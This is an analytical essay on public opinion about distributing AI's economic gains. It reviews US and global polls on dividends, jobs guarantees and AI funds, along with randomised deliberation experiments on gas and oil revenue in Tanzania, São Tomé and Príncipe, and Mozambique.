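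Support for a dividend looks lower when people choose from a list of policies. For *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), Verasight gave 1,000 adults a list of seven policies between 3 and 8 June and asked them to tick every one they would ask policymakers to adopt. The most popular, ticked by 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to fund a dividend for all Americans. Free retraining (37.3%), easier access to unemployment benefits (36.3%) and an end to tax breaks for data centres (35.9%) were so close that sampling error could account for the order.

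People could tick as many boxes as they liked, but six in ten did not tick the dividend. The gap between 39.9% and 69% is not purely an effect of the format, because a tax is a different policy from a share transfer. Still, people who say yes to a proposal when a pollster describes it may never have thought of asking for it.

### Guaranteed work or a guaranteed income

Surveys more consistently find that people would rather have a job than a payment. In *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to President Biden, describes a Blue Rose survey of 12,000 Americans. The pollsters asked people to imagine that robots and AI do almost all paid work.

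When respondents were asked who should own the machines, the largest group, though less than half, wanted every citizen to own an equal share. A larger proportion wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Trump voters were somewhat more likely than Democrats to favour private ownership, but more of them favoured broad sharing than private ownership.

The same respondents did not much like the world they were imagining. Young people and non-voters were the most likely to welcome the freedom to pursue their own interests, but fewer than 30% of either group did. Most groups preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income, but people who had voted for both Biden and Harris leaned towards basic income, and the middle-aged were more evenly split.

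Ramamurti concludes that policymakers should work out what a jobs guarantee would look like, but the scenario makes one hard to design. If machines can do almost all paid work, the state would have to create jobs that nobody needs a person to do, or keep machines out of jobs they could do. Creating jobs would cost public money, and restricting machines would raise prices. Respondents did not have to choose between these options or say how much either was worth.

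*Built on Shared Knowledge*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, reports a similar preference in a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries. The Project, a non-profit that gathers public input on AI, ran the survey with the Windfall Trust, which works on sharing AI's economic benefits. Participants could also read and vote on one another's reasons, which brings the exercise closer to deliberation than an ordinary poll, though still far from a process in which people question experts.

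Participants chose between a "Guaranteed Jobs Society", with shorter hours and better conditions, and a "Guaranteed Income Society", in which work is no longer central. They preferred the jobs society by 52% to 39% overall, and by 47% to 41% in North America. As described, the first would improve most people's working lives, while the description of the second doesn't indicate how large the income would be. Only 26.6% of participants thought their own job was good by their own definition, so they weren't defending the jobs they had. In its April coverage of the survey, TIME (2026) reported that 40% expected AI to automate their job within ten years and 21% thought it should.

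The alternatives a survey offers matter at least as much. Fortune (2017) reported a Pew Research Center survey in which 61% of Americans favoured a government income to cover basic needs if machines took over much human work, and 39% opposed it. In March 2026, Blue Rose asked 6,594 Americans what the government should prioritise to protect people from job losses caused by AI. Only 17% chose giving people money directly, while 54% chose creating jobs, 15% wanted no intervention and 14% were unsure.

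Opinion may have changed in nine years, but the Pew question had no jobs option. Blue Rose also offered unequal alternatives: "good-paying" jobs or only enough money for "basic needs". Neither survey shows how people would choose between a $60,000 job and a $60,000 income.

Open-ended survey questions can carry assumptions too. Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce* (2026), a survey of 2,702 registered voters in early April, asked what people should do "to earn a living and feel like they have a purpose" if AI keeps doing more of the work. Nearly 1,000 voters answered in their own words. Many suggested caring work or skilled trades, and some doubted that people's income should still depend on their earnings. The question assumes people will need to earn a living, so it would have been surprising if most had suggested a dividend.

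People also want different things from work. *What is Work For?* (2026), which groups 6,224 people by what they value in a job, finds that those who work mainly for the money are the most anxious about AI's effects on society, while those who value status or community worry more about losing their own job. Both groups might answer "jobs" in a poll, but an income could replace most of what the first group would lose without work and much less of what the second group would lose. An assembly could learn about this difference by asking members for their reasons.

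### Who should pay and who should manage the money

Some surveys do include a trade-off. In the March survey, Blue Rose Research asked which of two goals the government should prioritize. One was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI by funding new jobs and basic benefits, even if this limits American technology companies' profits from AI. The other was to give the companies incentives to keep America ahead, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Respondents favored helping workers by 58% to 20%, with 22% unsure.

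The result is unsurprising, because the first answer puts the burden on technology companies and the second puts it on workers like the respondents. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by a Washington think tank that specialises in technology policy, dismisses the whole report as Democratic messaging because its last slide ranks messages by how much they increase support for Democrats. That slide is a good reason to distrust the wording, but it doesn't explain why Trump voters also chose help for workers, by 50% to 24%.

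Blue Rose then asked how to pay for a programme to protect workers. Of the respondents, 49% chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI, and 27% chose a tax on the net worth of people with more than $50 million. Trump voters (50%) and Harris voters (47%) were about equally likely to choose the company tax, which is a better sign of broad support than the overall figure. Trump voters were less likely than Harris voters to choose the wealth tax (20% compared with 33%). The list had no option that would cost most respondents anything directly, such as a higher income tax or a cut in other spending.

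Companies could share the gains from AI directly, without the state. For *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026), Just Capital, a non-profit that studies what people expect of companies, worked with the Harris Poll to ask 1,000 US adults how companies should distribute the profits from AI. In the survey, which ran from 20 to 27 April, 63% put investment in the workforce among their top three priorities, and 57% put lower prices there. Among the 105 corporate leaders surveyed, 72% chose research and development and 54% chose returns to shareholders. Someone who wants cheaper products and better-paid staff may count as a supporter of sharing AI's gains without having a strong view on a public wealth fund.

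Whether people prefer services or cash may depend on who manages the money. When the Collective Intelligence Project asked what people would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. When it asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose direct cash payments to people and 9% chose government grants or better public services. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% wanted services for their community but cash from the global fund.

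The organisers suspect that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. This fits some of their other results, since 56% distrusted their own government and 48.7% named corruption as a worry about an AI wealth fund. But the two questions differ in scale as well as in who manages the money. The first is about the respondent's own community, and the second is about a global fund, which would struggle to run clinics in 64 countries even if there were no corruption. The explanation would be easier to test if half the participants, chosen at random, had read about a national fund and the other half about a global one, with the same list of options.

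For a new fund, 52% of participants preferred to have a small team of experts in charge. For one that had reached global scale, 69% preferred a large representative council. Participants favored choosing the council's members for expertise (48%) over election (34%) or government appointment (11%). Sanders's proposal for presidential appointees is closest to government appointment, the least popular of the three methods.

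Respondents' reasons for sharing the gains do not fit well with how they would divide the money. The most common reason, at 46%, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge, while 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs and 13% as payment for personal data. The shared-knowledge reason suggests that everyone has an equal claim, but 55% would give more to fewer people in real need when the budget is small, and 64% would start with the poorest regions even if AI had not caused their poverty. Equal dividends for the residents of one rich country would not satisfy either preference.

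These views come from an unusual group, which the organisers recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. Participants were mostly urban and used to digital tools, and 67% were under 35. An average of 16 people per country is too few to describe any one country, and the organisers do not claim that the sample is nationally representative.

### How few people vote on it

AI was a relatively low priority for American voters in the 2026 congressional midterm elections. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports a poll of 1,119 American adults conducted from 8 to 12 October by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 85% counted the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 35% AI.

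In that poll, respondents could call as many issues important as they liked. When people have to pick one, few choose AI. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026), 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts named AI as the top priority for Congress. Housing also got 1%, so the result doesn't mean that people are indifferent to AI. On election day, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, which left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

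In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% of senior congressional aides picked AI or data centres as one of the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living and 37% for health care. The 6% covers AI in general, including safety, privacy and electricity bills, so the salience of an AI dividend must be lower still.

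Many people are nevertheless worried. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults thought so in September, and that about eight in ten wanted the government to make protecting workers a high priority. The year before, *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found that 52% of 1,601 Californians expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor in their area within three years. Policies to protect workers from displacement had 69% support, and another 11% said their support would depend on the type of protection.

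Concern about the cost of living could make the distribution of AI's gains more important to voters. Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, but found that its importance had risen more than that of any other issue in a year. It argues that voters see AI and high prices as a single threat from a rigged system. A party could present a dividend from AI as help with the bills.

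The other is that one party adopts the idea. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, so either party could still do so. But the Republican response to Sanders's name suggests that a party that claimed the dividend would lose some of the other side's supporters.

### What new information might change

Survey experiments can test whether people would think differently if they knew more. Researchers show a fact to a random part of the sample and compare its answers with everyone else's. The review by Grimalda and colleagues found that facts about inequality change beliefs much more than they change demand for redistribution. Facts about AI might have a larger effect because they concern people's own jobs, but two recent projects on related questions measured other outcomes.

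In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), German employers estimated how much of the work in several occupations could be done by machines. Some then saw their estimates next to those of the country's Institute for Employment Research. The researchers asked whether they wanted to revise their estimates, then asked about their hiring and firing plans and the wages and profits they expected.

The same design would work for an AI dividend, but it would be difficult to choose which fact to give respondents. The institute's figure for tax clerks is 100%, because software exists for practically all of their core tasks. A respondent who mistook this measure of what is technically possible for a forecast that every tax clerk will lose their job would be worse informed than before.

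Blue Rose tested more than a thousand political videos in surveys between January 2025 and March 2026. Its example of a successful video tells viewers that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and that a new plan would guarantee them a job, health care and housing at the expense of corporations and billionaires. Videos with this kind of message raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. The test can't isolate the effect of the job forecast, because viewers heard it together with the promised benefits and the criticism of corporations and billionaires. It also measured support for a party rather than a policy.

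Small changes in a question's wording can shift answers more than giving respondents a fact does. Blue Rose asked two similar questions about optimism. When asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When asked about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. The first question seems to have offered a middle answer as well as "not sure", since its published shares add up to only 86%. A deliberative poll avoids this problem by using the same questionnaire before and after deliberation.

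The surveys give a deliberation a starting point. Hardly anyone wants the government to do nothing about AI (8.7% in Verasight's list of seven policies), and a tax on the companies that profit most appeals to both parties' voters. But no respondent had to decide whether to support the share transfer if it took $10,000 from their own retirement savings, or whether to accept a smaller dividend so that people who had lost their jobs could get a larger one. Opponents would raise those costs throughout a referendum campaign, and early polls on taxing wealth can differ widely from the result.

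## Randomised experiments on dividing oil and gas money

Few of the people in those surveys had heard anyone argue against their first answer. To find out whether argument changes minds, researchers can invite a random part of a survey sample to deliberate and use the rest as the control group. Because the invitations are random, any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the deliberation. Researchers have run randomised experiments on public money from oil or gas in Tanzania, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Mozambique. In São Tomé and Príncipe, they randomised who led the discussions, not who took part.

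### Why gas money is the nearest comparison

A country that has found gas faces several of the same problems as one that expects to grow rich from AI. The sum may be enormous, nobody knows exactly how large it will be or when it will arrive, and most people know little about it. Both countries must also decide whether to spend or save, whether to pay for services or hand out cash, and who should watch over the money. Tanzania found gas off its southern coast in 2010. *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues, 2020) puts the value of the reserves at roughly fifteen times the country's annual output. By comparison, the $7 trillion that Sanders's office expects its AI fund to hold is about a quarter of what the United States produces in a year.

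Countries with a lot of oil or gas often grow slowly and become more corrupt, which economists call the resource curse. One explanation is that a government with oil money doesn't need to tax its citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them. This resembles the worry that the owners of AI will stop sharing once they no longer need workers. *On the mechanics of the political resource curse* (Armand, Costa and colleagues, 2018) separates two versions of the problem, one in which people throughout the economy neglect productive work to chase a share of the windfall, and another in which politicians use the windfall to stay in power. The damage can begin before any money arrives. The paper cites a study which found that vote-buying rose in São Tomé after news of an oil discovery, compared with Cape Verde, another island country.

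Many economists want to keep oil and gas money away from politicians by putting it in a fund with strict spending rules. Others would pay it straight to citizens, as Alaska does, so that people notice when a government wastes money they could have received. Both of Tanzania's main opposition parties supported some form of direct payment when the experiment took place.

Dividing gas money differs from dividing the gains from AI in important ways. The gas in these countries belongs to the state, so participants didn't have to decide whether the public had any claim to it. AI companies belong to their shareholders, so a public would first have to decide how much to take. A gas field can't move, while an AI company can serve customers from another country. Gas production also doesn't threaten many existing jobs, so participants never had to choose between equal payments to everyone and larger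 ones to people replaced by machines. The experiments are therefore good evidence on how deliberation affects views about spending, saving and cash payments, but poor evidence on how a public would treat AI companies.

### Two days on natural gas in Tanzania

Sandefur and colleagues began by surveying 2,001 adults. They drew twenty districts at random, then ten villages or city blocks in each district and ten households in each of those, and interviewed one adult per household. Every respondent received a free mobile phone so the team could call back later.

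In half of the 200 villages and blocks, the team invited seven of the ten respondents, 702 people in all, to watch a thirty-minute video about the gas and the arguments for and against each policy. Researchers, industry representatives, campaigners and politicians from all three major parties contributed to the script. All 702 watched the video. The team then invited a random 401 of them to a two-day deliberative poll in Dar es Salaam, the largest city, in April 2015, and paid for travel and lodging. Of those invited, 370 (92%) came, so the event largely avoided the usual problem that most people decline.

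Participants met in 25 groups of about fifteen for four rounds of discussion, which alternated with sessions where they questioned experts. The organisers reshuffled the groups halfway through. Some weeks later, interviewers phoned the original sample and reached 1,857 people, or 93%.

The design separates the effect of information from that of deliberation, because 301 people saw the video but did not deliberate. It also shows whether participants influenced their neighbours, because three of the ten respondents in each chosen village saw no video. Those three did not change their answers any more than people in villages where nobody took part.

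Before the event, the researchers registered six outcomes, each an average of answers to several questions, so they could not later select the results they liked. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people in the villages where nobody took part.

| Outcome | Video only | Video and deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Support for selling gas abroad instead of using it for cheap energy | −0.02 | +0.27 |
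| Support for saving the revenue instead of spending it | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for direct cash payments | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for social services over infrastructure | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Knowledge about the gas | +0.13 | +0.33 |

The video taught people something but did not change their opinions. Deliberation taught them more and changed their opinions on several subjects. The evidence for these changes is strong on cash and selling gas but weaker on oversight, where chance could produce an effect that large about one time in fourteen. The paper's text gives the effect on opinions about social services as about 0.3 standard deviations, but its results table gives 0.13, which is the safer figure. Most of that effect came from one question that made people choose between services and infrastructure. On a scale from 1 (infrastructure)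 to 7 (services), participants moved from 4.8 to 5.3, while the comparison group fell from 5.0 to 4.7.

These figures cover everyone the team invited, including the 31 people who stayed away, so they slightly understate the effect on those who went. If the invitation had no effect on those who stayed away, support for cash among those who attended fell by 0.29 divided by 0.92, or about 0.31 SD. The interviewers failed to reach some people by phone, which could have biased the result, but under extreme assumptions about those people the fall is still between 0.21 and 0.34 SD.

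Deliberation had no effect on the preference for spending over saving. On a scale from 1 (save for the future) to 7 (spend now), participants who deliberated moved from 4.4 to 5.3, and the comparison group moved about as much, from 4.6 to 5.4. Yet according to the abstract, deliberation "reinforced" the preference for rapid spending. According to the abstract, it also increased support for limits on government borrowing, but there was no detectable effect on answers to the question about borrowing against future gas revenue.

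People's views on saving also depended on the question. In *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (2022), Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues asked people whether Tanzania should set strict spending limits like Norway's or loose ones like Ghana's. On average, people leaned slightly towards Norway's approach, even though the same people wanted to spend the money now.

Wanting to spend quickly can be sensible. Tanzania was poor and had room to grow fast, so money spent on a clinic in 2015 might have done more good than the same money spent later by a richer generation. Some economists, including some at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), accept this argument for poor countries, and it could also apply to AI. If AI makes future generations much richer, a fund that saves most of its returns would move money from poorer people to richer ones, so the public would have a reasonable case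 for wanting its dividend now.

### How support for cash fell

Participants rated the importance of giving some money directly to all households on a scale from 0 (extremely unimportant) to 10 (extremely important). Their average rating fell from 5.6 before the two-day event to 5.3 afterwards, while the comparison group's rose from 5.9 to 6.4. The effect is nearly one point, but more than half of it comes from the rise among people who did not deliberate. Support might have risen in that group because interviewers had switched from visits to phone calls, or because opposition parties were promoting the idea. Deliberation prevented that rise and lowered support a little. Supporters of an AI dividend might find this discouraging, but participants' average rating after deliberating was still just above the middle of the scale.

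Support fell more for payments to households with children or elderly members. It went from 7.4 to 6.1 among participants and from 7.4 to 7.0 in the comparison group, so participants who had doubts about universal payments were not simply switching to targeted ones. Deliberation had no clear effect on support for savings accounts for every child, which remained popular at about 0.7 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement). A payment that people cannot spend until they are 18 may seem more like an investment in education than a handout.

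Support for cash may have fallen because participants became more doubtful that payments would make the government more accountable, which is the main argument of the economists who recommend them. On a 10-point scale, agreement with this argument fell from 6.4 to 6.1 among participants and rose from 6.2 to 6.7 in the comparison group. Participants' belief that payments would reduce poverty and hunger did not clearly weaken.

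Most people in Tanzania already preferred public spending to cash before anyone deliberated, and deliberation strengthened that preference. One question used a scale from 1, for giving all the extra money to households, to 7, for giving it all to the government to spend. The average answer was 5.1 in the comparison group and 5.3 among those who would later deliberate. The global survey by the Collective Intelligence Project found a similar ranking when it asked about people's own communities.

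Even after two days with experts, four out of five participants also judged a cash dividend without knowing its rough size. The quiz asked how much each Tanzanian would receive per year if the government divided the gas revenue equally, and offered five ranges, from less than 1,000 shillings to more than a million. The share of participants who chose the right range rose from 10% before the event to 20% afterwards. In the comparison group, it rose from 9% to 16%.

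They learned much more about simpler facts. The share who knew where the gas was rose from 54% to 85%, and the share who knew that no revenue had arrived yet rose from 32% to 63%. But only 19% could correctly say whether the gas was worth more or less than the whole government budget, barely more than before. Guessing would give the right answer half the time, so many people must have made the same mistake or said they did not know.

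Organisers of a deliberation on AI wealth can fix this flaw by telling people how much a stake of each size might pay per person and asking about each amount separately. Otherwise, two people who both rate a dividend 6 out of 10 may be thinking of sums that differ by a factor of 100.

### The person who runs the discussion

After two days of discussion, a group may end up with its leader's opinion. The strongest evidence for this comes from São Tomé and Príncipe, a small island state that expected oil revenue. In 2004, with help from the Earth Institute at Columbia University, the country held public meetings across the islands on what to do with the money. *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations* (Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu, 2006) covers 148 discussion groups at 56 sites, where the organisers had assigned leaders to groups at random. In many cases, the leader's identity accounted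 for more than a third of the variation in the groups' conclusions.

A made-up example shows how much influence that is. Suppose four groups rate the importance of saving oil money out of ten. The two groups under leader A answer 3 and 7, and the two under leader B answer 6 and 10. The overall average is 6.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 25. Leader A's average is 5 and leader B's is 8. If every group had given its leader's average, the squared distances would add up to 9. The leader therefore accounts for 9/25 of the variation, or 36%. Some of any such share is luck, because a few groups with the same leader may happen to agree, but it can't come from like-minded groups choosing the same leader, because leaders were assigned at random.

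Sandefur and colleagues designed the Tanzanian event partly in response, and tested three ways a leader could distort a result. The leader could persuade members, members could keep quiet about views the leader seemed to dislike, or the leader could overstate how much the group agreed with the leader's own views.

To test for persuasion, the researchers surveyed the facilitators before the event and compared their views with their groups' views afterwards. A participant whose facilitator had started out 1 SD more favourable to a policy ended up 0.02 SD more favourable to it, and the data rule out an effect much above 0.07. To test for silence and false reporting, the researchers asked the facilitators and independent note-takers to describe each discussion. Neither set of reports leaned towards the facilitator's opinion, and one leaned clearly the other way, although the paper describes that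 result as no relationship.

The researchers also looked for pressure from other members of the group. They found no sign that participants moved towards the initial opinions of their group as a whole, or of its male, richer or better-educated members. This result is less certain than the one for facilitators, because random groups of fifteen start out with similar average opinions, which left little variation to study. On cash payments, the data are compatible with anything from a slight move away from the group's view to a strong move towards it, of more than half an SD for every SD of difference in peers' opinions.

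Several features of the design could explain why leaders mattered so much in São Tomé and so little in Tanzania. The Tanzanian facilitators had instructions to encourage people to speak and never to give an opinion. Participants heard a briefing from a panel with members from rival parties and could question experts, so they did not depend on the facilitator for facts. In São Tomé each group reached a common answer, which requires someone to sum up the group's views and gives the chair a chance to shape them. The Tanzanian groups were not asked for a verdict, and interviewers instead asked each person privately by phone weeks later.

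Tanzania's participants were also chosen at random, whereas São Tomé's meetings were open to the public. This difference probably matters less here. People who turn up to a public meeting may differ from the population, but there is no obvious reason they would follow a chair more readily than people chosen by lottery. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so any of the other differences could be responsible.

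The timing of the measurements may matter too. If a leader's influence fades when people go home, São Tomé's method would detect it but Tanzania's would not. That would be reassuring for a deliberative poll but not for a citizens' assembly, whose members agree on recommendations in the room, as São Tomé's groups did. An assembly on AI wealth could reduce the risk by moving facilitators between groups and holding a secret final vote. If it also assigned facilitators at random, anyone could check afterwards whether some had led their groups to unusually large or small dividends.

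### Telling the leaders or telling everyone in Mozambique

The Mozambican experiment dealt with the earlier question of who should hear about a windfall. Companies had found about 180 trillion cubic feet of gas off Cabo Delgado, a poor northern province where many residents knew little about the discovery. Armand and colleagues reported in 2018 that women, younger people and people with less education or income were the least likely to have heard of it.

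In 2017 a coalition that included the provincial government, universities, charities, and Christian and Muslim councils ran an information campaign. For *Does Information Break the Political Resource Curse?*, Armand, Coutts and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 206 communities to four groups. In 50 communities, the campaign informed only the local leader, usually a village chief whom the state recognises and pays. In 51, it also informed residents through public meetings, live theatre and leaflets delivered to their doors. In another 50, it did the same and invited residents to form committees of about ten people, which discussed how to spend future gas money and sent their priorities to the district administrator. The other 55 communities had no campaign.

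Where only leaders received the information, they kept it to themselves, and residents were no more likely to know about the gas than in places without a campaign. The researchers also gave each leader money to buy food for community meetings and checked how much the leader spent. Leaders in communities without a campaign kept 23% of the money on average. Where only leaders had heard about the gas, they kept 14 percentage points more. Where everyone had heard, leaders kept no more than those in communities without a campaign.

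The researchers tested many outcomes, so some differences would appear by chance. After correction for this, the probability that chance alone would produce so large an increase in pocketed money is 6% to 14%, depending on the method. The evidence is stronger for the difference between leaders who alone knew about the gas and leaders whose residents also knew, where the probability is 4% to 10%. Other measures are consistent with these results. Leaders who alone knew contacted other politicians more often, and residents in their communities bid a little more for a lunch with the district administrator in an auction the researchers ran.

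When everyone heard about the gas, the proportion of residents who knew of the discovery rose by 25 percentage points from 67%. Residents were more likely to attend community meetings, gave more to a local project for which the researchers matched donations, and felt that provincial and national leaders listened to them more.

The most striking result was that there was less violence near communities where residents had received the information. An Islamist insurgency that recruited locally began in the province in October 2017, about half a year after the campaign. In the year after the campaign, 13% of the communities without one had a violent event within five kilometres, and the figure was about 9 percentage points lower in the informed communities. Because violence was rare, this result depends on a few places, since about seven of the 55 communities without a campaign had an event.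 Residents' own reports support the result. Those in the informed communities were 5 percentage points less likely to say they had been involved in violence, including theft and property damage, in the past three months.

Violence was also about 5 points lower where the campaign told only leaders about the gas. Chance could easily explain that difference, but it could also explain the gap between the two kinds of campaign. The experiment therefore shows that informing residents reduced violence, but not that informing leaders alone had no effect.

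Armand and colleagues think residents were less willing to fight because they expected to benefit from the gas. The proportion who thought their household would benefit rose by 7 percentage points from 69%. The campaign gave people good reason for hope, since it quoted an IMF forecast that tax revenue could reach $500 billion by 2045 and told them that the law entitled local communities to benefit. But the government had not yet decided how much money would go to local authorities. A government that promised an AI dividend could calm people in the same way for a time but might face more anger later if the money never came, which a study that measures violence for one year cannot detect.

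Adding committees to the information campaign made little difference. Where residents also deliberated, they were somewhat more active in their communities (0.13 SD) but demanded slightly less accountability from leaders (0.06 SD), and both effects were only borderline statistically significant. Armand and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the committees as reserved for a few. They conclude by recommending "encouraging inclusive participation in decision-making" as a way to prevent conflict, but communities with committees were not clearly more peaceful than those with only the information campaign.

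These results look like the reverse of Tanzania's, where information did not change opinions and deliberation changed them a great deal, but the two experiments measured different things. Researchers in Tanzania asked which policies people preferred, while those in Mozambique mainly recorded what people did and how they saw their leaders. A fact can change someone's behaviour without changing their policy preferences, for example if they learn that a leader has something to hide. The treatments also differed. In Mozambique, 91% of surveyed households sent at least one member to a meeting, so residents knew that their neighbours and their leader had heard the same facts. That makes it easier to hold a leader to account, and Tanzania's video, seen by seven people in a village, may not have the same effect. The Mozambican committees were far less intensive than Tanzania's two days of discussion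 with experts in the capital.

Informing only leaders is a real risk with AI, because company executives and senior officials are likely to see revenue forecasts, draft agreements on share transfers and internal estimates of job losses long before the public does. If the Mozambican result holds elsewhere, a government that settles the main terms in private before consulting the public would lose one of the best safeguards against officials enriching themselves. A national information campaign might provide this safeguard even without a mini-public.

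### Wiser, or closer to the elite

The experiments leave room for disagreement about why deliberation changed people's minds in Tanzania. People may have come to understand the choice better, or they may have adopted the views of the experts from the capital after listening to them for two days. The researchers collected some evidence on this by surveying the elite.

In September 2015 they invited about 280 people from government offices, universities, development banks and non-governmental organisations in Dar es Salaam to hear the results of the poll. Of these, 124 answered eight of the poll's questions, at the event or by email. The table compares citizens' answers with those of the elite respondents who had not yet seen the poll results, on a scale from −50 (complete opposition) to +50 (complete support).

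| Proposal | Citizens who did not deliberate | Effect of deliberation | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell gas instead of using it for cheap energy | +20 | +10 | +9 |
| Save for the future instead of spending now | −24 | no clear effect | +1 |
| Avoid borrowing against future gas money | +8 | no clear effect | +20 |
| Give money to households instead of the government | −25 | −6 | −32 |
| Open a savings account for every child | +23 | −4 | −9 |
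| Spend on services instead of infrastructure | +12 | +10 | +5 |
| Publish gas contracts | +35 | no clear effect | +41 |
| Put international experts in charge of most of the money | +6 | +8 | −8 |

Deliberation moved citizens' views away from the elite's on services, international oversight and selling gas, but closer on the two questions about payments to individuals. After deliberation, citizens' average on cash for households was −31, almost the same as the elite's −32.

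The best argument that participants became wiser starts with their disagreements with experts and elites. Most experts on resource revenue advise governments to save a good part of it, but participants heard that advice and still preferred spending. They also moved away from the Tanzanian elite's views on oversight, which would constrain some of the officials in the elite sample. Their new opinions were consistent with each other: they wanted the government to sell the gas at a good price, spend the money on health and education, and accept more scrutiny. They gave these answers privately, weeks after the event, when nobody in Dar es Salaam could reward them. Watching the video alone did not change people's minds, so participants were not simply repeating its contents, and less knowledgeable participants changed their views about as much as others. However, the gain in support for oversight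 came mostly from men, whose support rose by 0.4 SD more than women's.

The case that participants moved towards the elite's views rests on who organised the event. Experts and political leaders in Dar es Salaam chose the six policy questions before any citizen took part. The participants travelled to the elite's city as guests and could question only the experts whom the organisers had picked. The tests for facilitator and peer influence measure differences between groups, so they would not detect elite influence if every group heard the same experts and moved in the same direction.

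Deference to economists would also explain some of the changes that look independent. Economists at the IMF, the World Bank and local universities thought that Tanzania should export its gas, and outside experts generally favour transparency. Participants whose views moved away from those of Tanzanian officials on these questions may have been deferring to the economists.

Cash is the clearest example. Before the event, richer people supported it much less. A household with twice the consumption of another scored about 0.28 standard deviations lower on the cash index, and deliberation lowered support by almost the same amount. Poorer participants changed their views the most, although that difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Poor people stood to gain most from cash payments, which would have taken the money out of officials' control.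 Participants could have had good reasons to change their minds, but they didn't know how large the payment would be, so they couldn't fully compare it with what the government would buy instead.

The evidence fits neither account completely. Participants refused to save and put services further ahead of infrastructure than the elite did, which simple deference can't explain. But the experts' influence explains the change in views on cash as well as better understanding does. The Tanzanian results therefore don't prove that informed citizens reject dividends, especially since participants on average still thought that giving some money to all households was more important than not.

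Tanzania's poverty also matters, because people who lack a clinic may prefer one to a small payment, while people in a rich country with clinics may not. Economists agree less about AI than they did about gas, so the choice of experts could matter more.

Organisers could test how much the experts matter by randomly assigning participants to hear one of two expert panels, one with an advocate of cash payments and one without, and comparing their answers. They could also tell half the groups the expected size of the payment. If support fell only without an advocate, or only when groups weren't told the size, the Tanzanian result would reflect the design of the event more than the public's views.

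The elite survey also tested whether public opinion changes elite opinion. The researchers showed 56 randomly chosen respondents the citizens' answers before asking for their own, and 67 answered without seeing them. Seeing the citizens' answers made respondents much less keen on saving, which almost closed the gap with the public. It also made them more favourable to spending on services. They became even more opposed to borrowing, which widened the gap with the public on that question. There was no clear effect on the other five questions.

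The project's summaries interpret this differently. Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2017), in *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*, concluded that the elite tended to align its views with the public's on most major issues. The 2020 paper reports only "modest support" for this. After both groups had been through their experiments, the gap between citizens and the elite had narrowed on six of the eight questions, but on four of those six it narrowed by less than 2 points on the 100-point scale. The 124 respondents had chosen to take part, and a sample that small could reveal only large effects.

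The result on saving still deserves attention because the elite and the public disagreed more on that question than on any other except savings accounts, and officials may give citizens' answers more weight when they see that the citizens have considered a question at length. But the experiment did not compare poll results from deliberating citizens with results from an ordinary survey, so it does not show that the deliberation made the difference. It also did not measure whether any official changed a policy, which is harder than giving a survey answer because spending the gas money sooner would cost the budget a great deal.

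## Deliberative polls on income, pensions and AI rules

Tanzanians in one experiment became less keen on cash payments after two days of discussion, but a single experiment in a poor country cannot show whether deliberation has the same effect elsewhere. Organisers have run other deliberative polls on basic income, taxes and pensions in the United States and East Asia, and on rules for AI in the United States and India. Most of these polls have weaker designs than the Tanzanian experiment, so it is harder to tell what the discussions changed.

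### How organisers measure a change of mind

In September 2019, 523 American voters met in Dallas for a long weekend of discussion on five national issues. *America in One Room*, a summary by Stanford University's Center for Deliberative Democracy, which helped to organise the event, reports that participants' score on seven factual questions rose from 46% beforehand to 60% afterwards. The score of a control group of 844 people rose by 1 point, so the event accounts for about 13 points of the participants' 14-point gain.

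A control group also guards against mistaking regression to the mean for persuasion. Some people who rate a proposal 10 out of 10 would rate it lower on another day. Since they can't rate it any higher, the strongest supporters look more moderate on average when asked again, even if nobody has persuaded them. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) covers 26 proposals from the Dallas event that sharply divided the parties. On an annual wealth tax, Democrats who had started at 10 ended at 8.3 on average, and Republicans who had started at 0 ended at 1.8. Regression to the mean probably explains part of these shifts, but on all 26 proposals the move toward the middle remained significant after comparison with the control group.

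Subtracting the control group's change does not correct for unrepresentative attendance. If everyone invited fills in the first questionnaire, organisers can check for this by comparing the age, income, education and opinions of those who came with those of people who declined. If those who came rated basic income 5 out of 10 and those who declined rated it 3, the event would over-represent supporters of basic income. The Dallas control group allows a similar check. Republicans who attended initially rated their own party 67 out of 100 and the Democrats 20, close to the 71 and 19 given by Republicans in the control group.

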